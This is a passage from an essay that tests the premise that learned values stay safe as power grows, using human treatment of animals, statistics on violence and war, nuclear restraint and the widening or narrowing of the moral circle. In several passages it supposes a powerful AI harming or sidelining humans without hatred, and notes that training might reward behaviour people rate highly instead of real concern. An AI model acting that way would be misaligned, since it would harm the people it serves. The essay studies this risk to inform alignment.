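These farms often treat animals in ways that would horrify most pet owners. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* reports that farmers typically take calves from their mothers shortly after birth, and commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic.

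### Wild animals and extinction

Biomass, the total weight of a group of animals, gives a rough idea of how much of the living world people have taken over. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild species made up about 4 per cent of total mammal weight. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) uses a 2023 update led by Lior Greenspoon, which gives 36 per cent for humans, 59 per cent for livestock and pets, and 5 per cent for wild mammals, including whales. Dogs weigh about as much in total as all wild land mammals.

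The human figure comes from multiplying 7.95 billion people by an average weight of 50 kilograms, which gives 398 million tonnes. The wild figure is much less certain. Researchers had population totals for only about 6 per cent of wild land species, though these make up most of the weight, and used a statistical model for the rest. Critics who worked from local population densities got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) considered unreasonably high in *Reply to Santini et al*. Even if the critics were right, the wild share would rise only to about 8 per cent.

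*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, roughly 200 million tonnes each. Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Counting extinctions would miss most of the damage to marine mammals, which lost about 70 per cent of their biomass over this period, mainly to industrial whaling, but only about 2 per cent of their species.

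People probably began driving large animals to extinction long before they farmed. Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed at least a tonne survived the last 50,000 years or so. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) argue in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* that humans were the main cause. Large animals had flourished for more than 30 million years, through many changes of climate, and then disappeared at different times on different continents while most small species survived.

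Researchers disagree about whether humans or climate caused the extinctions of large animals in the late Quaternary. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers and found that 82 attributed the extinctions mainly to humans, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both. Many of these papers cover a single region or species, so the even split doesn't mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. Global studies overwhelmingly favour a human cause, as do nearly all studies of islands. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* inferred the past population sizes of 139 surviving large species from their genomes, and also found that the spread of humans explained their decline better than climate did.

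The hunters may not have known the effect of their hunting. Suppose a mammoth population would grow by 4 per cent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 5 per cent of the animals each year. The population shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year. Over 25 years it loses about a quarter of its members, which people might put down to bad luck or migration. Over 500 years, a population of 100,000 falls to about 240. These rates are invented, but they show how people could wipe out a species by taking slightly too much, without wanting it gone.

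The current extinction rate is harder to judge. In 2019, IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that about a million species were at risk, and that species were dying out at least tens to hundreds of times faster than the average over the past 10 million years. Recorded extinctions are far fewer. *Circling the drain*, which argues that there is an extinction crisis, reports just under 700 vertebrate species lost over 520 years, although many small, poorly studied species must have disappeared unrecorded.

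In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) counted 102 genera (groups of closely related species), mostly mammals and birds, that went extinct in the past 500 years. The slowdown in extinctions they report might be a success for conservation, or the most vulnerable groups may have already gone.

### Where people have held back

Humans have also protected animals that could not demand it. A ban on commercial hunting of great whales took effect in 1986, and some populations have recovered well. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell to about 450 in the 1950s, but Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that there were about 25,000, close to the number before whaling. But marine mammals as a whole have recovered only slightly, and Norway and Japan still hunt whales commercially. Most countries also gave up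 little by supporting the ban, because petroleum and vegetable oils had already replaced whale oil for most uses.

Large animals have also returned to much of Europe. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s wolf numbers have grown by more than 1,800 per cent, and beaver and European bison numbers by more than 16,000 per cent each. These populations started very small, but their growth required people to tolerate animals that can kill sheep or flood fields.

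By 2024, governments had designated about 17.6 per cent of the world's land and 8.4 per cent of its seas as protected or conserved areas, though protection is weak in many of them. The High Seas Treaty, which came into force in January 2026, lets countries create protected areas in waters that belong to no state, which cover nearly half the planet's surface.

Farm animals have gained less. The European Union banned the barest type of cage for laying hens from 2012, and the share of American hens kept outside cages rose from under 10 per cent to about 40 per cent in the decade to 2024. The Sentience Institute found that public pressure had begun to move hens out of cages, but that the share of animals on factory farms had barely changed.

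Most people still eat meat. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian, down from 6 per cent in 1999, and 1 per cent called themselves vegan. In India, about 39 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were vegetarian, which suggests that culture can restrain the appetite for meat.

People can also be extremely generous to individual animals. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets. Turner and Pope's account of the drowning child may help to explain why the same people think so little about pigs, since they live with their pets but never see the sheds where the pigs they eat are raised. Byrnes's account, in which inborn detectors respond to things like faces and voices, would also predict that people feel little for fish. Whatever the explanation, people protect animals most readily when they find them appealing and have to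 give up little to protect them.

### Concern for animals and what people eat

Surveys suggest that most people think animals matter, so the record shows a failure to act on values rather than narrow values. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 32 per cent of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, and another 62 per cent said animals deserve some protection. Only 3 per cent said they need little. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 75 per cent of American adults said they usually bought products from animals that farmers had treated humanely. But about 99 per cent of the country's livestock live on factory farms, so most of these people must have been mistaken or have overstated how often they bought such products.

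Thinking hard about ethics doesn't make people's diets match their moral views. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60 per cent of American ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, but 37 per cent said they had eaten some at their last evening meal. Ethics professors were more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat, but about as likely to eat it.

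People may also adjust their beliefs about animals to suit what they eat. Steve Loughnan and colleagues gave Australian students either dried beef or cashews to eat, then asked them about animals in a supposedly separate task. Those who had eaten beef felt moral concern for fewer kinds of animal and thought cows deserved less of it. In a later experiment, Brock Bastian and colleagues showed meat-eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep. The participants thought an animal had less of a mind if they had read that it was going to a slaughterhouse rather than to another field.

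These small experiments are a problem for premise 2, that values generalize sensibly to new situations. Turner expects an agent to protect its values from anything that would corrupt them, but the students seem to have cared less about cows after eating beef, without noticing the change. An agent that benefits from harming a group could similarly come to believe that the group doesn't matter much, and would then feel no conflict between its values and its conduct.

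Arguments can change behaviour a little. Schwitzgebel and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Campus receipts showed that the share of meals with meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who discussed meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who discussed charity. Results like this are unusual. Seth Green and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 112 attempts to reduce consumption of animal products found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations.

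People treat farm animals better as voters than as shoppers. In 2008, more than 63 per cent of Californian voters supported a law against cramped cages, when cage-free eggs made up less than 10 per cent of egg sales in the state. A shopper who pays extra changes almost nothing, but a voter can help change the rules for everyone. An all-powerful ruler's decisions would be more like votes in this respect, so what people buy is a somewhat pessimistic guide to how such a ruler would treat animals. Still, in 2022, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming.

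### Harm without hatred

Hardly anybody wants chickens to suffer. Farmers crowd them into sheds because it makes meat cheaper, and companies that clear forests for palm oil usually aren't trying to harm orangutans. Critics of the argument from human values expect a powerful AI to harm people in much the same way. Yudkowsky has pointed out that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to destroy them, because it could use their atoms for something else.

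Humans living alongside a powerful AI would be more like wild animals than livestock. People breed chickens to eat them, but an AI would have no obvious reason to breed humans. It might want the land, energy and materials that humans depend on, just as farmers want the land that orangutans live on.

If humans are useful to an AI at first, horses are a better comparison. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and cars had replaced them, so most owners no longer had a reason to pay for their food, even though nobody had turned against horses.

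A defender might reply that people harm animals because they are poor, and that an AI with plentiful resources could be kind. Some people do harm animals because they are poor. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, probably more than the forests can sustain, and many of them have little other meat. Rich countries have also let wolves and beavers return.

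But over the longer term, wealth has mostly increased the harm, because it let people buy more meat, even though it also let them spend more on treating animals well. People slaughtered about 8 billion land animals in 1961, or fewer than three per person, compared with nearly 11 per person now.

How people treat animals is serious evidence against the conclusion that learned values are *likely* to be safe, because that conclusion requires people in general to stay safe when they have much more power. Most people care about animals to some extent and have overwhelming power over them, yet still pay for their suffering in exchange for fairly small benefits. An AI that cared about humans as much as the average person cares about pigs would be a catastrophe. Even one that cared about humans as much as Europeans now care about wolves might leave people with only a few reserves and control their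 numbers.

### People who do care about animals

The same evidence weakens the other two conclusions much less. Some people give up meat for life because they care about animals that can't reward them and they will never meet. One vegan reader of Turner and Pope's 2022 essay reported giving animals the same moral importance as human children. The reader suspected that this feeling came from parental instincts, noting that even meat-eaters call themselves "cat moms", and thought researchers should find out how those instincts work and try to reproduce them.

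People like this are a strong reason to study humans. They are in some ways better evidence than loving parents, because there is no obvious evolutionary reason for people to love pigs. Fear of retaliation can't explain their restraint either. If researchers understood why one sibling becomes a vegan and another doesn't, they would know something about how a learner comes to care for beings much weaker than itself.

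Vegans are also evidence that safe learned values are *possible*, though less decisive evidence. They care about animals despite having far more power than them, but each vegan has only an ordinary person's power. Caring about animals also doesn't determine how someone would treat them. Some philosophers who care deeply about wild animals think people should eventually intervene in nature to reduce suffering caused by predators, parasites and hunger. Someone with that goal and unlimited power might redesign every ecosystem on Earth, and might decide that some creatures would be better off never existing. Humans might not want an AI to care about them in this way.

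The same reader also objected to using humanity's average behaviour as the standard, because developers need only one artificial agent to be kind, not a whole civilisation, and they can choose the best human examples for it to learn from. This is a fair answer to critics who say that developers can't build such an agent, but it doesn't support the claim that safe values will emerge by default.

### An AI that people train to serve them

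Another defence is that humans are a poor stand-in for AI in this comparison. Nothing shaped people to serve chickens. Chickens didn't choose which human thoughts to reward and couldn't replace a farmer who treated them badly. Developers, by contrast, train an AI largely on how it treats humans and can correct it when it treats them badly. Dogs may be a better comparison for the AI, since people bred them for thousands of years partly for how they behave towards humans. Most dogs are gentle with their owners, although no dog has been much more powerful than its owner.

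This is the best reason to think that an AI might treat humans better than humans treat animals, and it weakens the animal record as evidence about how an AI is likely to behave. But it is hard to combine with premise 5, that AI training resembles human learning in the respects that matter. If an AI will be kind because its training differs from a human upbringing in an important way, then most of the reassurance comes from the training and less comes from the example of human beings. Developers would still have to show that they had rewarded real concern for people and not just behaviour that people rate highly.

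The defence also applies only to those the AI learned to serve. People taught to be kind to their neighbours have often been indifferent to pigs, and an AI that learned to be kind to its users might be equally indifferent to animals, or to digital minds if any can suffer. It would have learned from human writing, in which people often take for granted that a more intelligent species may use a less intelligent one as it likes.

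## Whether violence has declined as human power has grown

People's power over one another has grown along with their power over animals. If people have become less violent at the same time, perhaps human values hold up or even improve as people gain power, which would support premise 4. But this inference works only if violence has declined and better values are the reason. Policing, for example, could reduce violence without making people kinder.

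### The case for a decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has declined in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). His most reliable data are on homicide, because coroners' and town records in parts of Europe go back centuries. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated about 24 homicides a year per 100,000 people in 15th-century England and 150 in 14th-century Florence, according to the site HumanProgress. Most of western Europe now has about one. Pinker (2013) writes in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* that Europe's homicide rate fell at least 35-fold between the Middle Ages and the 20th century.

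Better medicine probably explains some of the decline. Eisner told the broadcaster Hirshon that until the 19th century many victims took hours or days to die, and a modern hospital might have saved some of them. But Pinker, in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, points out that many of the declines he describes happened before the late 19th century, and that until then doctors killed about as many patients as they saved.

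Pinker also estimates that tribal societies, which had no state, probably lost people to war at five times the rate of early states. *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (Godfrey, 2019) quotes his further claim that modern Western countries, even in their worst centuries, suffered no more than about a quarter of the average non-state rate. These estimates come from excavated skeletons and anthropologists' counts, and critics dispute them much more than the homicide figures. One difficulty is that a small society can have a very high death rate without being unusually aggressive. A raid that kills five members of a band of 500 has killed 1 per cent of them, the equivalent of more than three million Americans today.

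The third part of Pinker's case is what the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the Long Peace. The great powers have not fought one another since the Korean War ended in 1953. Western European countries, which had started about two new wars a year for six centuries, have not fought one another since 1945. By Pinker's figures, wars killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people in the world each year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War and less than one in the early 21st century.

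### Ordinary people and heads of state

Homicide rates mostly show how ordinary people behave, and ordinary people have not gained the kind of power premise 4 is about. In one respect they have lost power, since a modern person who stabs a neighbour is more likely to face a court than a medieval villager was. Trends among the powerful are more relevant, and Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* found that killings by or among the elite seem to have fallen disproportionately. But kings were also bringing their nobles under control during these centuries, so the nobles may have been as willing to kill as before but had fewer opportunities.

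War is a better test, because it shows what a few people do when they command everybody else's labour and weapons. Pinker blames three men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, for more than half of the 20th century's deaths from war and genocide. He offers this as a reason to think that the century was unlucky. For premise 4 it is more worrying than that. Billions of people lived through that century without killing anyone, and their good behaviour did nothing to offset what a few rulers did. (All three had fought their way to power, so they are poor evidence about the average person.)

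Averages are also misleading because a few wars are far larger than the rest. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) illustrates it with height. If Americans' heights followed such a distribution with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

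Clauset finds that for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the probability that a war kills *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*^−1.53. Wars at least ten times as large are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare (10^0.53), so each tenfold range of war sizes accounts for about three times as many deaths as the range below it. A century of small wars is very weak evidence about the total harm that leaders will do, because most of that harm comes from the rarest events.

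*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) traces the largest wars to escalation. In its data on conflicts since 1946, fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier the next year as to subside by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of getting worse.

### How long a peace has to last

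Because large wars are rare, a long period without one may be luck. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled data on 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They found that wars with at least 5 million deaths began on average 93 years apart. If such wars occur at random, a 60-year period has about a 52 per cent chance of containing none. They found no trend in the number of large conflicts since 1500, and concluded that the data neither support nor contradict a recent change.

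They also argue that the historical record understates the danger, because the worst possible war has not happened yet. They fitted a curve to the death tolls of the largest conflicts, capped at the world's population, and used it to estimate the true average. Scaled to today's population, the estimated average for large wars was about 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the record.

*No peace in our time?* replies that a larger population should produce more large wars if people are as violent as ever. When Cirillo and Taleb adjust for population, the average wait between such wars falls to 35 years. A 60-year gap would then occur only about 18 per cent of the time, which makes luck a less plausible explanation, though still a possible one.

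Clauset tested the Long Peace more directly, using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8. He then simulated many histories by keeping the dates of all 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940.

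That figure counts a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. For a 64-year period chosen in advance, a simple calculation from the average rate of large wars gives about a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer such wars, which is still not very surprising. Clauset calculated that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend (University of Colorado Boulder, *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII*, 2018). He estimates that, if nothing has changed, each century has a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly in battle as the Second World War.

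However, a test that needs another century of data could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset accepts this, and says only that any change can't have been dramatic. Other researchers have looked for dates when the pattern of war deaths shifted. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) analysed wars of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around both 1910 and 1950. Those two dates fit 40 terrible years followed by a recovery at least as well as they fit a steady decline.

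The political scientist Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), denies that there has been any decline. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he reports that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the median rate at which countries started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. The rate may still be no lower than it was in 1815, although there are also many more countries now.

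In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to Taleb, Pinker accepts much of his critics' statistics. He writes that the Long Peace describes the past, is not a forecast, and concerns only great powers and developed countries. Among those countries, war fell essentially to zero, and conscription and military spending as a share of the economy fell sharply. Clauset's data cover the whole world, where more wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset fewer in Europe, so Pinker and Clauset could both be right.

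Pinker and Clauset also measure different things. Pinker divides deaths by population to estimate a person's chance of dying violently. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset agrees that this chance has fallen and says the decline is compatible with a stable rate of wars of each size. Premise 4 requires comparing the harm leaders do with the harm they could do. Stable totals look like restraint by that standard, since weapons have become far more powerful. But Pinker himself says that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, so greater power led to greater harm over that period.

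### The record since 2022

In his reply to Taleb, Pinker also said that territorial conquest had all but vanished. Russia attempted such a conquest with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the figures on organised violence have worsened since. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a leading source of these figures, counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024 (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, *Organized violence 1989-2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims*). Its researchers also reported that more states were actively supporting armed groups in other countries (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2025).

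Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, eight of them between states. Both figures are the highest since the data begin in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Roughly 153,000 of the deaths were battle-related, or 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide. That is higher than the rate of less than one that Pinker gave in 2013, but still far below the rates of the 1940s and 1950s.

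Another 76,500 people died in one-sided attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of the massacres that reportedly followed a paramilitary group's capture of the Sudanese city of El Fasher. These deaths bear more directly on premise 4 than deaths in battle do, because the killers had almost complete power over their victims.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons gave a few leaders the ability to kill hundreds of millions of people, and nobody has used one in war since August 1945. This may be the most impressive example of restraint in history, but 81 years is a short time for judging a small annual risk of nuclear war.

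| Chance of use each year | Chance of no use in 81 years | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is good evidence against an annual risk of 3 per cent. But it barely distinguishes a risk of 0.1 per cent, which many people might accept, from one of 1 per cent, which would make nuclear war likely within a century. Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war became more destructive, and he doesn't claim that the world is safer overall. An agent that rarely did harm but might one day kill most of humanity would not be safe.

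Fear of retaliation could explain most of the restraint. The only country to use atomic bombs did so when no other country had any. Pinker argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was less dangerous than people think, because leaders in such a crisis are like people on a ladder, who grow more frightened with each rung and look for a way down. If he is right, the leaders held back because they were afraid for themselves and their countries.

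Wars against countries without nuclear weapons are better evidence of values. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that made using the weapons seem unthinkable. But leaders also had to consider how their allies and the other superpower would react. The taboo may also be weak among the public. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most of the Americans surveyed approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians that would save 20,000 American soldiers.

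### Which causes would survive unlimited power

Pinker suggests several causes for the decline of violence, and most of them work by changing what an attacker stands to gain or lose. A state punishes attackers, which also gives their potential victims less reason to strike first. Trade makes buying things more worthwhile than plundering them, and makes other people more valuable alive than dead. Deterrence makes an attack too dangerous. None of these incentives would restrain a ruler whom nobody could punish, who needed nothing from anyone and had no rival to fear.

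Democracy and international organisations restrain leaders in a similar way, by giving other people the means to refuse or penalise them. Braumoeller likewise attributes trends in war to international orders, or shared expectations about how countries will behave, rather than to the spread of humanitarian values. The evidence for some of these causes is mixed. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, for instance, re-examined an earlier analysis and found no sign that trade makes war less likely. If trade doesn't explain the decline, either changed values or deterrence might explain more of it.

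Changed values are the only one of these causes that would directly support premise 4. Pinker thinks that ideas such as human rights and wider empathy made violence less acceptable. Eisner, in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, suggests that shifting cultural ideals of how to live may explain long-term changes in violence between individuals. But he is writing about a rise in such violence between 1960 and 1990, so if he is right, values can also change for the worse within a generation.

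The war in Ukraine offers some support for the importance of values. Darwinian Conservatism (2022), a blog, summarises an article in which Pinker named five supports of the Long Peace. Three of them, trade, membership of global organisations and the legal ban on wars of aggression, applied to Russia and failed to prevent the invasion, while the other two, democracy and humanist ideals, did not apply. We would expect this if values mattered most, but it is a single case, and Russia's leader also lacked democratic checks on his power. Values and institutions are also hard to separate, since people who wanted peace built many of the institutions that now help keep it.

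Pinker's account of human nature is another reason for caution. He thinks people still have the violent motives they had before 1945, because two generations are far too short for evolution to remove them. He thinks they also have motives that inhibit violence, such as empathy and a moral sense, and that circumstances determine which prevail. He says a chance to exploit a victim at low risk can trigger violence. Someone with unlimited power would have that chance every day.

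## Whether moral concern has widened as human power has grown

Pinker attributes the decline of violence partly to wider empathy, but the idea that sympathy spreads outwards over time is much older than his book. The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that people's benevolence at first covers only the family, then expands to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how they treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with this passage. Philosophers now use "moral circle" for the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake.

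If people came to care about more beings *because* they grew more powerful, an AI with learned values might do the same, which would support premise 4. But if moral concern widened because weak groups became strong enough to insist on better treatment, that history gives people little reason to expect good treatment from an agent they can't influence.

### Opinions, laws and conduct

The size of a society's moral circle depends on whether one looks at what people say, what the law grants or what people do. Most Americans say animals deserve protection, yet most of the meat they buy comes from factory farms. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981, the last country to do so, but didn't make owning slaves a crime until 2007. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people worldwide were in forced labour in 2021.

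Laws can also extend further than people's sympathy. New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in an agreement of 2012 and a law of 2017, largely because people with bargaining power spoke for the river. Māori tribes had pressed their claims to it for more than a century, and its new status was part of the settlement. The moral circle may therefore be narrower than the law suggests.

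*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale for measuring people's opinions about what deserves moral concern. It lists 30 entities, from family members to plants and villains. Participants place each one in the inner circle of moral concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the boundary (0). Putting something in the inner circle means accepting a duty to ensure its welfare. In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44 out of a possible 90. They ranked family and friends highest and most other humans above animals, but gave villains less concern than plants.

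People with the same total score can differ in a way that matters for premise 4. Someone who puts half the list in the inner circle and half outside the boundary scores 45, as does someone who puts half in the outer circle and half on the fringes. With unlimited power, the first person might destroy half the things on the list without regret. The second, whose concern is wider but weaker, would have at least some reason to spare everything.

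Scores do predict some behavior. Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher scores were more likely to volunteer, and *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* found higher scores in two groups of unusual altruists than in a comparison group. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022) covered 36 countries and found smaller moral circles where people trusted one another less and saw more inequality and social breakdown. These findings don't show whether moral circles have grown, because that would require asking the same questions repeatedly over many years.

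### Forty years of surveys

In *Emancipating Sexuality*, Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) used the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, to measure acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 50 societies, acceptance rose by an average of 0.10 over about 17 years. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of them and fell by more than 0.05 in five.

Acceptance rose most where measures such as life expectancy, education and income had improved most. The proposed explanation is that freedom is of little use to someone struggling to survive. Once people have more choices, they start to value freedom, and they find it easier to support other people's freedom if others support theirs. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the causal part is somewhat speculative, because the survey doesn't follow the same people over time.

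Their index is also an odd measure of the moral circle. Accepting gay people probably brings them further into it, but accepting divorce mostly gives more freedom to people who were already inside. Anyone who thinks a foetus has moral standing will see the growing acceptance of abortion as a narrowing of the circle.

The trend is also far from universal. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries and found that countries' values had moved apart, especially on tolerance. Tolerance rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed roughly level in Asia and Africa. Variation between countries in how justifiable people consider homosexuality more than doubled.

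*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), an appendix to an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, examined a broader index of support for freedom and equality in 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995. Between each country's first survey and its latest, the average rose only from 0.35 to 0.36. Welzel had published charts showing steady rises in such countries. According to the appendix, he had assumed that all differences between age groups were permanent differences between generations, then added an automatic increase for each year. His estimates therefore showed attitudes in Rwanda becoming more progressive during the decade of the genocide.

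China's score fell from 0.41 to 0.39 while its people became many times richer and its government far more powerful. This fits particularly poorly with the idea that power widens concern.

Tolerance can also fall after rising, as Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows for the United States.

| Share of Americans who | Early figure | Peak | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
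| Favour legal same-sex marriage | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022 and 2023) | 65% |
| Find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% |
| Find changing one's gender morally acceptable | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 38% |

Most of the change was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55 to 37 per cent in about four years. But these losses are much smaller than the earlier gains. Worldwide, Gallup's *Global Acceptance of Gay and Lesbian People* (2026) reports that in the median country 40 per cent of adults say their area is a good place for gay people to live, more than in most years before 2020.

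Concern for one group doesn't reliably spread to others. In countries where acceptance of gay people rose significantly after same-sex marriage became legal, acceptance of immigrants and ethnic minorities usually rose less. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) found that support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens had fallen across 25 countries. The odds that someone supported it dropped by about a fifth per decade, while the odds that someone considered homosexuality justifiable nearly doubled.

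### The belief that morals are declining

Most people think morality in general is getting worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people were becoming more or less moral. On 84 per cent of them, a majority reported a decline. Results from 59 other countries were similar. In a later experiment, participants said the decline began around the time they were born.

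Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at surveys that asked about the present, such as whether someone had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. If kindness had declined, the answers should have worsened. Among about 4.5 million responses from 1965 to 2020, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation. People may perceive a decline because they hear mostly bad news about strangers and forget bad things that happened long ago.

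These results are evidence against moral decline, but they don't show improvement. Americans became nearly three times as rich over those 55 years, and their reports of everyday decency barely changed. Whatever made them more accepting of gay people doesn't seem to have made them kinder in general.

### Beings that lost their standing

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the moral circle seems to have expanded steadily only because modern people leave out everything they have expelled from it. Ancient Greeks treated the gods' wishes as matters of state. Many societies fed their dead and kept land in the family because their ancestors were buried there. By contrast, modern courts sometimes override the wishes of the dead, and Europeans once ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

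One reply is that people stopped honouring the gods because they stopped believing in them. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that a man who sets no mousetraps because he thinks there are no mice isn't being humane. Likewise, someone who stops sacrificing to gods he no longer believes in isn't being callous. But Gwern objects to counting every expansion of moral concern as progress and every contraction as a corrected mistake, since no evidence could then count against the trend. His best example is the dead, who certainly existed and are weaker than any living group, though people disagree about whether they still have interests that anyone can harm.

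People can therefore stop caring about a group because their beliefs change, even if their values stay the same. An AI that cared about all conscious beings would stop caring about humans if it concluded that they weren't conscious in the way that mattered. The students thought less of cows after eating beef, which suggests that such conclusions can be convenient as well as mistaken.

Societies have also withdrawn moral concern from people whose existence nobody doubted. Jews gained equal legal rights throughout the German Empire in 1871. In 1935, the Nazi government took away their citizenship, and Germany and its collaborators went on to murder about six million Jews. Germany was among the most scientifically advanced countries in the world, but neither technical power nor education prevented this. Concern for Jews disappeared even as legal concern for animals grew, with the same government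 passing a strict animal protection law in 1933.

In *Freedom Rising*, Welzel describes a much longer reversal, in which oppression grew after people invented states and freedom began to recover only recently. If he is right, greater collective power went with less regard for the people under it for most of recorded history.

### Whether abolition was bound to happen

The end of legal slavery is probably the largest expansion of the moral circle on record. If it was bound to happen as societies developed, other powerful agents might follow a similar path. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition was not inevitable, and that a technologically modern world with widespread legal slavery was a real possibility.

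Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years with little organised opposition to the institution itself. In Britain, a campaign that Quakers helped start grew until nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire. The Netherlands was also rich and commercial, but it had no comparable mass movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863.

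MacAskill draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who argues that the American War of Independence made the British anxious to restore their moral reputation. Without that war, the British campaign for abolition might have come much later or failed. Slaveholders in the American South would also have remained in the empire, where they could have joined Caribbean planters in opposing abolition.

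Other historians attribute abolition to deeper causes. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once Caribbean sugar had lost its economic importance. Seymour Drescher gave strong evidence against this in 1977 by showing that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament ended the slave trade. Thomas Haskell suggested instead that trading in long-distance markets led people to consider the remote effects of their actions, and so to feel responsible for distant suffering. That would make abolition likely in any advanced market society, but the Dutch had such a society and only a weak abolition movement, which is difficult for his account to explain.

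C. L. R. James and many later historians gave more credit for abolition to enslaved people. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence. In Jamaica, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled less than two years before Parliament voted for abolition.

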